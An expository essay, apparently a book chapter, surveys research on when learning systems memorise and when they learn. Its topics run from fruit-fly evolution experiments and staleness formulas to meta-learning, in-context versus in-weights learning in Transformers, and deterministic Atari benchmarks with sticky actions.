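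Chollet infers from human learning that the world changes, and another selection experiment bears more directly on this inference. Fruit flies had to choose between an orange and a pineapple medium for laying their eggs. One selection regime always favoured orange and another always favoured pineapple, and in both the flies had only their inborn preference to go by. Two other regimes favoured the same constant choices but let the flies first learn from experience which medium to avoid. The populations in these two regimes evolved better learning, although the right choice never changed. An inborn preference may be weak or take many generations to form, and until then a fly that learns has an advantage. The ability to learn therefore does not prove that the environment is changing.

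The genome's limited capacity is another reason to learn in a stable world. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which hold 750 megabytes at two bits each. The seven-piece chess tablebase would fill about 24,500 genomes.

Simulations of foraging animals give Chollet some support. Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment was relatively constant, or when the animals were short-lived and couldn't spend much of their lives exploring. But once learning had evolved, the frequency and size of environmental changes had surprisingly little effect on how long the animals spent learning or how fast they learned. Lifespan and the distribution of food had much larger effects.

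Dunlap and colleagues describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They add that the definition of change differs markedly between models, and that comparisons between living species rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. This is a problem for Chollet's argument, which infers what the world of a single species' ancestors was like from that species' abilities. The biology supports his claim that change can make learning worthwhile, but not the stronger claim that more change always calls for more learning, or that a static world calls for none.

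### Tracking in a world that stays the same

A program with too little memory for its task is in a similar position to an animal with too small a genome. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argue that continual updating can be useful even when the task stays the same, contrary to the common view. They distinguish algorithms that converge on one best solution from algorithms that track, adjusting to whatever is best at the moment.

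A program moves back and forth, one step at a time, along a very long road whose surface is black or white in stretches of 100 steps on average. The colours never change. The program has to predict the colour at the next step, and it can store only one colour. If black and white are equally common, always predicting the same colour is right half the time. If the program instead keeps replacing its stored colour with the latest one, it is wrong only when it enters a new stretch, so it is right about 99 per cent of the time. A program with room for a map of the whole road could do better still and would never need to update the map.

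Updating makes up for the missing memory because the program stays in one part of the world for a while. If it jumped to a random point on the road at every step, the last colour it saw would barely help it predict the next. Sutton and colleagues show that tracking can beat any converging algorithm on a small stationary task they call the Black and White problem, and again on computer Go. Go has fixed rules but far too many positions to store, and positions within one game resemble one another much more than they resemble positions from other games.

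In a third experiment, Sutton and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts its step size as it learns. The step size determines how far each new example moves the stored values, and a large one has much the same effect as a short memory window. Adjusting it greatly improved long-term performance on the Black and White problem. It made only a small difference on a comparable problem where the learner converges, because such a learner eventually settles on the same solution anyway.

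Chollet's contrast between static and changing worlds therefore leaves out how much the program can store. If a program cannot remember a road, it cannot distinguish a fixed road from one that someone keeps repainting.

### Updating a network

Most neural networks do not track anything after training, because their developers then hold the weights constant. In a language model, this fixes what is in the weights at the training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. If a fact changes at rate γ, the probability that the stored version has gone stale by time *t* after the cutoff is

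$$1 - e^{-\gamma t}$$

Of facts that change every four years on average, such as who holds a certain office, 22 per cent will be out of date after one year and 39 per cent after two. For facts that change every 50 years, the figures are 2 and 4 per cent. Parts of a model's knowledge therefore go out of date at different rates, and a single accuracy figure can hide a large decline in accuracy on the facts that change fastest. The spam filters whose error rates reached nearly 49 per cent on later mail are a measured example of the same problem.

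Some of a model's knowledge may already be out of date at its training cutoff. Suppose an official took office three months before the cutoff, after a predecessor who served for eight years. If texts about the office appear at a steady rate, 97 per cent of those written during the two officials' terms name the predecessor. Training on all of them equally is like using a very long memory window. A model can avoid naming the predecessor as the current official if it learns to connect each statement with its date, because the answer to who held the office in March 2020 does not change.

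Further training on new data can update a network, but the network cannot overwrite one entry at a time as a table can. A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies its two inputs by *w₁* and *w₂* and adds the results. The correct output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), and the weights *w₁* = 0 and *w₂* = 1 produce both.

Now the correct output for (1, 0) changes to 1. If training continues on that example alone, *w₁* rises to 1 but *w₂* doesn't change, because it is multiplied by zero. The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0) but gives 2 for (1, 1), where the correct output is still 1. Lowering *w₂* to 0 would make both outputs correct, but training on (1, 0) alone can't do that. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

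Training on both examples together would have prevented it. A common remedy, called replay, mixes old examples with the new ones, but the store of old examples is a table that can become outdated. If the table still contains the old answer for (1, 0), replaying that answer pulls the network back towards the mistake the update was meant to correct.

A network can also lose the ability to learn new information. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, using ImageNet photographs and problems in which a system learns from rewards. Across many variations of the network and learning algorithm, standard deep-learning methods gradually became worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. Unlike forgetting, this affects performance on the task the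 network is currently learning. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to random values, so the weakness is in the standard methods and not in neural networks as such.

The staleness formula can take in both problems. Let *f* be the rate at which training on other things destroys a correct entry, and *u* the share of an item's appearances from which the network actually learns the new answer. The fraction of the time that the network lacks the right answer is then

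$$s = \frac{\gamma + f}{\gamma + f + up}$$

A table has *f* = 0 and *u* = 1. For an item that comes up every 100 steps and whose answer changes every 1,000, this gives the earlier figure of 9 per cent. If other training also destroys the entry every 250 steps on average, the figure rises to 33 per cent. If nothing destroys the entry but the network learns from only one appearance in ten, it is 50 per cent. A network that updates badly can therefore be out of date even about common cases that simple overwriting would have protected.

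Correct answers may also arrive late. In the detection of malicious software, the label of a new program can take anywhere from days to years to settle. If every answer arrives *D* steps after the item came up, even a perfect table has an up-to-date entry only a fraction

$$\frac{p}{\gamma + p}\, e^{-\gamma D}$$

of the time. With the same item and a delay of 500 steps, the entry is stale 45 per cent of the time instead of 9. Methods that wait for a rise in the error rate before they retrain have a further delay, because the system has to make the errors first.

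### Keeping the answers outside the network

An alternative is to keep changeable facts outside the weights. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Replacing one document doesn't change the others, so *f* is zero for the collection, and the new version is available immediately. The network finds the answer in the passage and uses it. This rule is like the one in the game with 20 symbols, where copying the label from the list worked however often the labels changed.

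External memory also changes what *p* stands for. A system that learns from the questions it receives updates an item only when that item comes up, so rare items go stale. The keeper of a collection can check an item that nobody has asked about for years. For example, a national statistics office can correct a small town's population on the day it publishes a new count, and the next person to ask gets the new figure.

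Checking still takes effort, and the formula shows how to divide it. Suppose users ask about two items equally often, and the keeper can make one check every 100 steps. The first item's answer changes every 1,000 steps on average, and the second's every five. If the keeper divides the checks equally, the first entry is stale 17 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent, an average of 57 per cent. If all the checks go to the first item, its entry is stale 9 per cent of the time and the second practically always, an average of about 55 per cent. The keeper does better to give up on the second entry, because almost every result would be out of date by the time anyone used it. As with the animal whose food changes before every meal, tracking a very fast change is wasted effort unless one can observe the answer at the moment of use. A live search for a share price does this without storing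 anything.

A collection of documents can only supply what someone has written down and the search can find. If the search returns an old page, the model still receives an outdated answer. If it returns nothing useful, the model has only its weights to use. When a correct passage contradicts what the model stored in training, the update works only if the model follows the passage. A network that has learned to answer from its weights may ignore its input, and replacing documents does not change that.

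## How varied training tasks make a network learn from its context

Whether a network relies on its input or its weights depends on its training. A network does in-weights learning when it stores information in its parameters during training, and in-context learning when it works out the task from examples in the current input without changing its parameters. Copying labels from the list in the 20-symbol game is a very simple kind of in-context learning.

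One way to produce this ability is meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each training task has solved examples and questions, and training adjusts the network until it answers the questions correctly. But only the answers are scored, and *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can get them right without using the examples.

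In the paper's main example, each task concerns one object. The network receives several pictures of the object lying on a table, each labelled with the object's angle, and has to give the angle in a new picture. The angles are measured from a reference position that differs from object to object and can't be guessed for an unfamiliar object without the labelled pictures. But with only 50 objects in training, the network can memorise each object's reference position in its weights and work out the angle from the new picture alone. It then does well on new pictures of those 50 objects and badly on any other object, because it never learned to find a reference position from labelled pictures.

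Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation of this kind by an equation:

$$I(\hat y^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Here *x\** is the question, *ŷ\** the network's answer, *D* the solved examples and *θ* the parameters the network learned in training. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that the examples add no information about the network's answer for anyone who already knows the question and the parameters. Swapping one object's examples for another's would not change the answer. This does no harm if the question alone determines the correct answer, but it is a failure if the correct answer depends on the examples.

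### Tasks that contradict one another

A network can ignore the examples in its context when a single function solves all the training tasks. Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single fixed function solves them all. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives a simple case in which one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another swaps the labels. A picture of a dog does not reveal which task it belongs to, so the network has to look at the examples.

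Researchers usually create such tasks by reshuffling the labels for each task. With five classes, all five labels are equally likely given the picture alone, so the network needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information from the examples to identify the right one. A network that ignores the examples is right a fifth of the time, however much it has stored. For tasks with numerical answers, Rajendran and colleagues add the same random number to every answer in a task, in both the examples and the questions. In the task with the objects, this is equivalent to moving the reference position, and the network has to work out the shift from the examples.

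Shuffling does not suit every task. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests medicines from a patient's symptoms and earlier responses to treatment. Each patient is a separate task, and the system should learn from the medical history. Nobody can assign medicines to symptoms at random, so the system could memorise the patients in the training data and ignore their histories. It would then seem very accurate in training but adapt poorly to new patients.

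For such cases, they propose a penalty on what the network stores. A network that ignores the examples needs all 50 reference positions in its weights, whereas one that reads them from the examples needs none. The first network therefore has to hold more information, much as a table of sums takes more bits than a rule for addition. During training, each penalised weight is a random number with a learned mean and spread, and the network minimises

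$$\text{error on the questions} + \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, N(0, I)\big)$$

The second term grows as the distribution of the weights, *q(θ)*, moves away from a standard bell curve, which contains no information about the tasks. This penalty does not apply to the weights that adapt the network to the examples, so it limits what the network can store without limiting how it learns from a new task. If the factor β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is too small, the network memorises. If β is too large, the network cannot store even what all the tasks have in common.

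They tested the penalty on two kinds of meta-learner. MAML adjusts the network's weights with a few steps of training on the new examples, so it is not strictly an in-context learner. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the examples into a list of numbers that the network takes as an extra input. The tests used new objects and new classes. In the classification tasks, each class kept the same label throughout training.

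| Test | Learner | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles, mean squared error | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Angles, mean squared error | CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes, 1 example of each | MAML | 7.8% correct | 83.3% correct |
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes, 5 examples of each | MAML | 50.7% correct | 94.1% correct |
| Photographs, 5 classes, 1 example of each | MAML | 26.3% correct | 43.6% correct |
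| Photographs, 5 classes, 5 examples of each | MAML | 41.6% correct | 53.8% correct |

Guessing would get 5 per cent of the characters and 20 per cent of the photographs right, so MAML without the penalty had learned little that helped with a single example. Weight decay on all the weights reduced the CNP's error only from 8.48 to 6.86, which suggests that ordinary regularisation does not address the problem. The improvement on photographs is less impressive than it looks, because copying the label of the nearest example gets 41.1 and 51.0 per cent right.

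On the task with the angles, networks that memorised had a lower training error than those that used the examples, so a developer who chose by training error would wrongly pick a network that memorised.

Rajendran and colleagues measured how much shuffling helps by making tasks contradict one another and how much it helps by adding variety. They used MAML to train a network to sort photographs into five classes after seeing one example of each. When the groups of classes and their labels never changed, the network got 30 per cent of new cases right. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 43 per cent, and mixing the groups as well raised it to 46 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from making the tasks contradict one another.

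Tasks without contradictions do not always lead to memorisation. Rajendran and colleagues found that MAML reached 98 per cent accuracy on new handwritten characters in five-class tasks, even when the labels stayed the same, provided they stopped training early enough. With enough different characters, learning to use the examples can evidently be easier than storing every label. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) got a similar effect without shuffling labels. They pushed the network's settings for different tasks apart, which raised accuracy on handwritten characters by about 36 per cent.

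### Learning from context when no label changes

Language models learned to use examples in their input without anyone setting up mutually exclusive tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the cause in the statistics of the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

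A Transformer received eight drawings of characters, each followed by a number as its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth drawing. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could have stored all the labels. In some sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, and a second character appeared three times so that the network couldn't just repeat the most common label. These sequences are called "bursty" because characters come in clusters, as words do in a text. The network can solve them either by recalling the label from its weights or by finding a matching drawing and copying its label.

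Two tests then measured these methods separately. In the test of in-context learning, the eight pairs showed two characters absent from training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing between the two would be right half the time. In the test of in-weights learning, the ninth drawing showed a character from training that did not appear among the eight pairs, so the network had to recall its label from 1,600 possibilities.

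Several properties of the data strengthened in-context learning, and most of them weakened in-weights learning:

- Clustering: the more sequences were bursty, the better the network learned from context. In a sequence without clustering, the context usually doesn't contain the answer.
- The number of characters: in-context learning improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Stephanie Chan and colleagues reached by rotating and mirroring the drawings. More characters mean more labels to store and fewer appearances of each.
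- Several labels per character: the label varied from one sequence to the next but stayed the same within each sequence. This makes the sequences partly contradict one another.
- Variation among the drawings of a character: 20 different drawings led to more in-context learning than a single repeated one, because variation made storing harder without making comparison equally hard.

In these experiments, no network kept both abilities until some characters were made much more common than others. Stephanie Chan and colleagues made the probability of a character proportional to its rank raised to the power −α, so their α is 1 higher than Hutter's for the same distribution. At α = 1, the networks both learned from context and stored the labels of the ten most common characters. Among 12,800 characters, these ten make up 29 per cent of draws at α = 1, compared with 0.08 per cent if all are equally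 common and 94 per cent at α = 2. At α = 1, the common characters therefore repeat often enough for the network to store their labels, and enough draws are of rare characters to make the context useful. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, though the best α for keeping both abilities may differ under other training conditions.

The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, although they had as many parameters and saw the same data.

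In the main experiments, the correct answers never changed, and the sequences came from one distribution throughout. A changing task is therefore not necessary for in-context learning to develop. It required a context that usually contained the answer and a set of labels that the network was slow to memorise. However, the ability was narrow. The test paired new characters with the familiar labels 0 and 1, and the score compared only those two labels, so a network could pass by finding the most similar drawing in the context and copying its label.

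### Stable tasks and reliable examples

Evolutionary theory predicts that change favours animals that learn from experience, as long as that experience is a reliable guide. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested directly whether change also favours in-context learning. They separately varied how stable the task was from one training step to the next and how reliable the examples in the context were.

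In one set of experiments, the network received ten points on a wave and had to predict another. The wave at step *t* was

$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$$

with a height *A* and a horizontal shift *φ* that could change after each step. The new values were a mixture of the old ones and fresh random ones, with a share α for the old. At α = 1 the wave never changed, and at α = 0 it was new at every step. Adding random noise to the ten points made the examples less reliable.

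The other experiments used Omniglot. Each of the 1,623 characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1, which stayed the same from one step to the next with probability γ and otherwise flipped. The measure of stability here is α = 2γ − 1, which is 0 when labels are as likely to flip as to stay the same and 1 when they never change. The context contained two labelled characters, including the one the network had to label. The label shown for that character was correct with probability ρ, so it gave no information at ρ = 0.5 and was always correct at ρ = 1.

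To find out which source a trained network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it a context from an unrelated task. The context then implied one answer, and the current training task implied another. They measured the network's error relative to each and combined the two into a preference score:

$$S_{ICL} = \frac{E_{IWL}}{E_{ICL} + E_{IWL}}$$

*E_ICL* is the error relative to the answer that the context implies, and *E_IWL* is the error relative to the answer of the training task. The score is near 1 when the network follows the context, which makes *E_ICL* small, and near 0 when it follows its weights.

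The networks relied more on their weights when tasks were stable, and more on the context when tasks changed and the examples were reliable. With waves, the score fell steeply as stability rose, and the networks relied almost entirely on their weights when the wave no longer changed. With characters, the reliability of the examples was the main influence at any stability below about 0.95, and the score fell sharply only as stability approached 1.

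The staleness formula may explain why the drop comes so late. At α = 0.95, a label flips at 2.5 per cent of steps, which is equivalent to replacing it with a random label at 5 per cent of steps. Each step has 128 questions, so each character comes up about once every 13 steps. Even a table that overwrote its entries immediately would be stale 39 per cent of the time and wrong about 19 per cent of the time, and a network updates more slowly than that. Copying from the context is more accurate than the table if the examples are more than about 81 per cent reliable.

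The exception was the networks trained on characters with perfectly reliable examples (ρ = 1). They still strongly favoured the context when no label ever changed, although stability made the examples unnecessary. When ρ is below 1, copying the label is sometimes wrong, so a network that has stored a fixed set of labels does better. At ρ = 1, both methods can be right every time, so neither has an inherent advantage in accuracy. Ku and colleagues conclude that using the context may require almost no resources in a Transformer, or that storing the labels may be too hard to learn. In animals, by contrast, learning keeps using resources, which is a disadvantage when conditions are stable.

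When two methods work equally well, a network should learn the easier one first. Ease of learning was measured by adding up the network's errors over all of training, in settings where only one method could succeed. For characters, learning to copy from the context was easier than memorising 1,623 labels. For waves, memorising was easier, because a network can store one wave quickly but needs a complicated procedure to fit a new wave to ten points.

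These differences matched the order in which the methods appeared. When characters' labels never changed, networks used the context at first and gradually came to rely on their weights. With waves of medium stability (α = 0.8), they relied on their weights first and later learned to use the examples. Ku and colleagues then made storage easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with highly stable labels and 95 per cent reliable examples. The networks then relied on their weights first and switched to the context later.

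That final switch is odd, because 100 labels that change about once in 2,000 steps should be easy to keep up to date, and the context was wrong 5 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the weight updates shrank during training. Towards the end, the weights could hardly keep up with even rare changes, which would have made the context more reliable.

### Why the ability can fade

The exception may also depend on how long training lasts. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reused the Omniglot sequences with fixed labels, but always included the character to be labelled in the context, so copying was always enough. They trained for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as in the 2022 experiments. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The training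 loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline in in-context learning.

Ku and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, a thousandth of that. With more training, their networks might also have come to rely on information stored in their weights instead of on the context, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Singh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network gives up copying labels from its context, even though the method works, because copying is never quite perfect. A Transformer divides its attention among all the items in the context, so the wrong items always get a small share. Suppose that three of eight examples match, and that each gets about 148 times as much attention as one that does not. The matching examples then receive 98.9 per cent of the attention. If the network's confidence in the correct label equals that share, storing the label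 can still reduce the loss by bringing the confidence closer to 100 per cent.

They have better evidence that in-context learning and in-weights learning compete for room inside the network. Wider networks, which can carry more information from layer to layer, kept in-context learning for longer. When the data allowed only one of the two methods, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. The extra width therefore seems to have slowed the fading by reducing competition, not by improving the ability to use context.

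In-context learning faded later when the training data were harder to memorise. One comparison used two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 160 drawings of each of 1,600 characters and the other with 20 of each of 12,800. In-context learning was stronger and faded more slowly on the dataset with more characters. When character frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked and declined later, but with an exponent of 2 it never appeared. Adding layers had no consistent effect.

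Only weight decay seemed to stop the fading altogether, at least for as long as the experiments ran. This suggests that the circuit for using context needs smaller weights than a store of labels does. Weight decay also favours the more general solution in grokking, but networks there learn that solution last, whereas in these experiments they learned it first and lost it without weight decay. However, networks that kept in-context learning this way stored few labels or none.

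Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain fading with a simple model. It contains one predictor that stores an answer for each input and another that combines the labels in the context, and for each input it uses whichever has the lower expected error. With *C* possible labels, and after *N* examples of the same input, the loss of the storing predictor exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

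$$\frac{C-1}{2} \cdot \frac{\ln N}{N}$$

The storing predictor's excess loss shrinks towards zero. The in-context predictor's loss has a floor that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant. Bryan Chan and colleagues plot one setting with ten possible labels and eight examples in the context. If one of the eight has an irrelevant label, the in-context loss cannot fall below about 0.028. By the formula, the storing predictor's loss drops below that after roughly 2,000 examples of the same input.

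The network therefore switches from context to weights at a different time for each input, early for common ones and late for rare ones. During this transition, it uses its weights for common inputs and the context for rare ones, as in the experiments with unequal frequencies. If new cases keep arriving, or if the answers are too noisy to store, the context should remain the better source. Bryan Chan and colleagues found this pattern in Transformers trained on artificial data. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes than with five, and it did not fade when they added enough noise to the inputs. Their theory does not settle the case studied by Singh and colleagues, because both methods can in principle do equally well there.

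### The same contest in language models

Large language models can both recall facts and learn from examples, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether long training weakens these models' ability to learn from examples. Bryan Chan and colleagues ran a small experiment on Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where a person lives, so that it memorised answers such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told the model that Kaitlyn lived in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where she lived. Before the extra training, the model always gave the city in its input. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and even when it did not, it assigned the memorised answer a higher probability than before.

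The eight questions show that storing a fact can make a model less likely to accept a correction to it, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined conflicts between memorised facts and the input in language models of several sizes. In one of its examples, a model has learned in training that Argentina's men are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until the final of 2026, but its input may contain the new result. For six kinds of fact, the study compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer in its input and to the memorised answer.

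A topic's frequency affected some models differently from others, and the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant shifted the balance between memory and context in different directions in different model families. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose could substantially change how much a model relied on memory. A single test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will follow its context. Always following the context would not be ideal either, since someone may have planted false information in it.

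The choice of examples in training matters for language models too. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained models on questions with examples, and tracked how much the models relied on their weights, learned from the examples or copied the examples' answers. When the examples were chosen at random, models copied less as training went on and used one of the other two methods instead. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to the question, models copied more, and they were less accurate if no similar example was available. Training on examples that nearly always contain the answer seems to favour copying over learning the task.

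If storing information in the weights and learning from context compete for the same parts of a network, separating them might help. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) proposes doing this by encoding the examples and the question in separate internal spaces.

### How many tasks are enough

A network may use its examples only to recognise which stored task it faces, instead of learning a new task from them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a way to tell the two apart. Each of their tasks is a list of eight hidden numbers, *w*. Each input is another list of eight numbers, *x*, and the answer is the sum *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …* plus some noise. A Transformer receives up to 16 solved examples and predicts the answer for the next input.

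The network was trained only on *M* tasks drawn at random, with fresh inputs each time. For this training distribution, the best method is to keep a list of the *M* tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. For tasks that can have any hidden numbers, the best method is ridge regression, a standard formula that computes the hidden numbers from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero.

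A case with a single hidden number shows the difference. Suppose that training contained only the tasks *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, and the new task is *w* = 2. The examples are *x* = 1 with answer 2, and *x* = 2 with answer 4. Of the stored tasks, *w* = 1 fits far better, so the first method predicts 3 for *x* = 3. Ridge regression computes

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{10}{5.25} = 1.90$$

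where σ² = 0.25 is the variance of the noise, as in the experiments. It predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6. More examples bring ridge regression closer to 6 but leave the first method at 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer behaved like the first method, doing as well as possible on tasks from training and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even those midway between two training tasks and far from both.

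Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by adding training data without adding tasks. Below it, more data made the network rely more on its stored tasks. Above it, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression, although choosing among the stored tasks would have given a lower training loss. To check whether the network was simply storing the tasks imprecisely, they compared it with a method that chooses among the stored tasks after blurring each one by the best possible amount. The network also did better than this method on new tasks.

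The number of tasks needed was small compared with the number of possible ones. If each stored task covered a tenth of the range of each hidden number, covering every combination of eight hidden numbers would take 100 million tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of hidden numbers from 8 to 16 and 32, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 33,000 and 66,000, while the number of stored tasks needed for the same coverage would grow exponentially.

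The threshold also depends on the network. It was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller Transformer. Enlarging that Transformer raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy.

Small networks trained on fewer tasks than the threshold showed the same rise and decline as in the Omniglot experiments, first approaching ridge regression and then moving away from it towards their stored tasks. The time to the turning point roughly doubled when the number of tasks quadrupled. Above the threshold no turning point appeared, even when Raventós and colleagues trained four times as long. They acknowledge that training was still finite. Since Singh and colleagues found fading only after much longer training, the threshold might move in longer runs.

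### Is a learned procedure just another stored answer?

Someone who agrees with Chollet could object that the network is still relying on memory. On this view, training on tasks from a fixed distribution stored a procedure in the weights, and applying that procedure to a new set of examples is retrieval.

The network stores a procedure, ridge regression, that works for any list of eight hidden numbers. Although the distribution of tasks was fixed, a new list drawn at random from it has practically no chance of matching one from training. It makes sense to distinguish such a network from one that can only choose among stored tasks, since the two give different answers on new tasks and the difference can be measured in the experiment.

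A stored procedure can also handle some changes that a table cannot. If the hidden numbers change, a network that computes ridge regression needs no new training, provided that the new task is within the family the procedure covers and the context contains examples from after the change.

The procedure can fail completely on tasks outside the family. Suppose the answer is the square of the input, and the examples are *x* = −2, −1, 1 and 2 with answers 4, 1, 1 and 4. Ridge regression fits a multiple of *x* and gets *w* = 0, because the positive and negative inputs cancel. For *x* = 3 it predicts 0, but the correct answer is 9. More examples of the same kind do not help, since no value of *w* describes the task. A network that has learned only this procedure would need further training, or a second procedure and a way to choose between the two.

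What a network learns also depends on how frequent each kind of task was in training. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden numbers from a different distribution, and above the threshold the network again learned the best method for that distribution. The best method for one distribution is generally not the best for another, so a shift in the frequencies of tasks can lower accuracy even if every new task still belongs to the family.

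A network that uses the examples during training can still fail on new tasks, because the way it learned to adapt to the training tasks may not work on others. Rajendran and colleagues call this learner overfitting. It can happen even if the tasks are mutually exclusive, because contradictions between tasks prevent the network from ignoring the examples but do not determine how it uses them. Adding more varied tasks reduces the problem, just as more varied examples reduce ordinary overfitting.

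On Chollet's scale, this is local generalisation, but to new tasks of a known kind rather than to new examples of a known task. It would not count as developer-aware generalisation, because the researchers chose the family of tasks in advance. It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. Their training text contains a huge variety of tasks, but Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide the text into tasks and measure their diversity. Without that measure, nobody can compute a diversity threshold for a language model, or say in advance whether a new task belongs to a family the model has learned.

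## How game-playing agents memorise fixed environments

Computer games are easier to study than a language model's training text, because researchers know exactly what the task is and can change one part of it at a time. A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly observes the game, picks an action and receives a reward, usually in points. Most agents learn by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that led to more reward. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so unlike a spam filter, it can memorise a whole sequence of actions.

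Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented a platform that connects learning programs to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They intended it as a test of general ability, since every game is different and challenges human players. But the console had no source of random numbers. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain, each game on the platform starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same actions always lead to the same outcome. The score is then a function of the button presses alone:

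$$\text{score} = F(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n)$$

A program can play back a good list of button presses without looking at the screen, but finding the list is harder. The platform offers 18 actions, and an agent that picks one every five frames makes about 12 choices a second. Ten choices make 3.6 trillion possible sequences, so trying them all is hopeless for even one second of play.

### The Brute

An algorithm called the Brute searches for such a list of actions. It builds a tree of its games so far, in which each branch is one history of actions and screens. At each point in the tree, it records the reward that followed each action and where the action led. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to know both for certain. The Brute then works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best course from every point. It mostly repeats the best game it has found, but occasionally takes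 a random action in case that leads to a better one.

A lookup table keyed to the whole history of screens and actions could in principle solve any finite task. Most such tables are far too big to fill, but in a deterministic game an agent needs only the entries along one good sequence of actions. The screens in such a game add no information to the key, because the earlier actions already determine them.

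According to Machado and colleagues, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in tests from 2015. In their own tests on five games, they compared it with DQN, a neural network that estimates from the last four frames how much reward each action will bring. The Brute scored highest on two of the five. Each program played 50 million frames, about ten days of continuous play, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games played.

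| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions are the remedy that Machado and colleagues propose. On every frame, there is a 25 per cent chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The delay is usually tiny. A new action has to wait *k* frames with probability 0.75 × 0.25^*k*, which averages a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped, which contradicts its own statement that an action has a 25 per cent chance of not being carried out right away.)

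A recording plays back exactly only if every change of action takes effect immediately. Each change has a 75 per cent chance of doing so, so for a recording with 20 changes the probability is 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent. Each delay moves the game onto another branch of the tree, usually one that the Brute has hardly explored. Its score fell by 96 per cent in Asterix and 90 per cent in Space Invaders, even though the version tested could keep statistics on random outcomes and so could in principle have learned to cope. DQN's scores changed by at most 11 per cent, because it responds to the current picture, which looks much the same a few milliseconds later.

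Sticky actions may also make some games slightly harder for all programs. A third program, which learned from hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost 18 per cent of its score in Asterix and 19 per cent in Space Invaders, still far less than the Brute lost.

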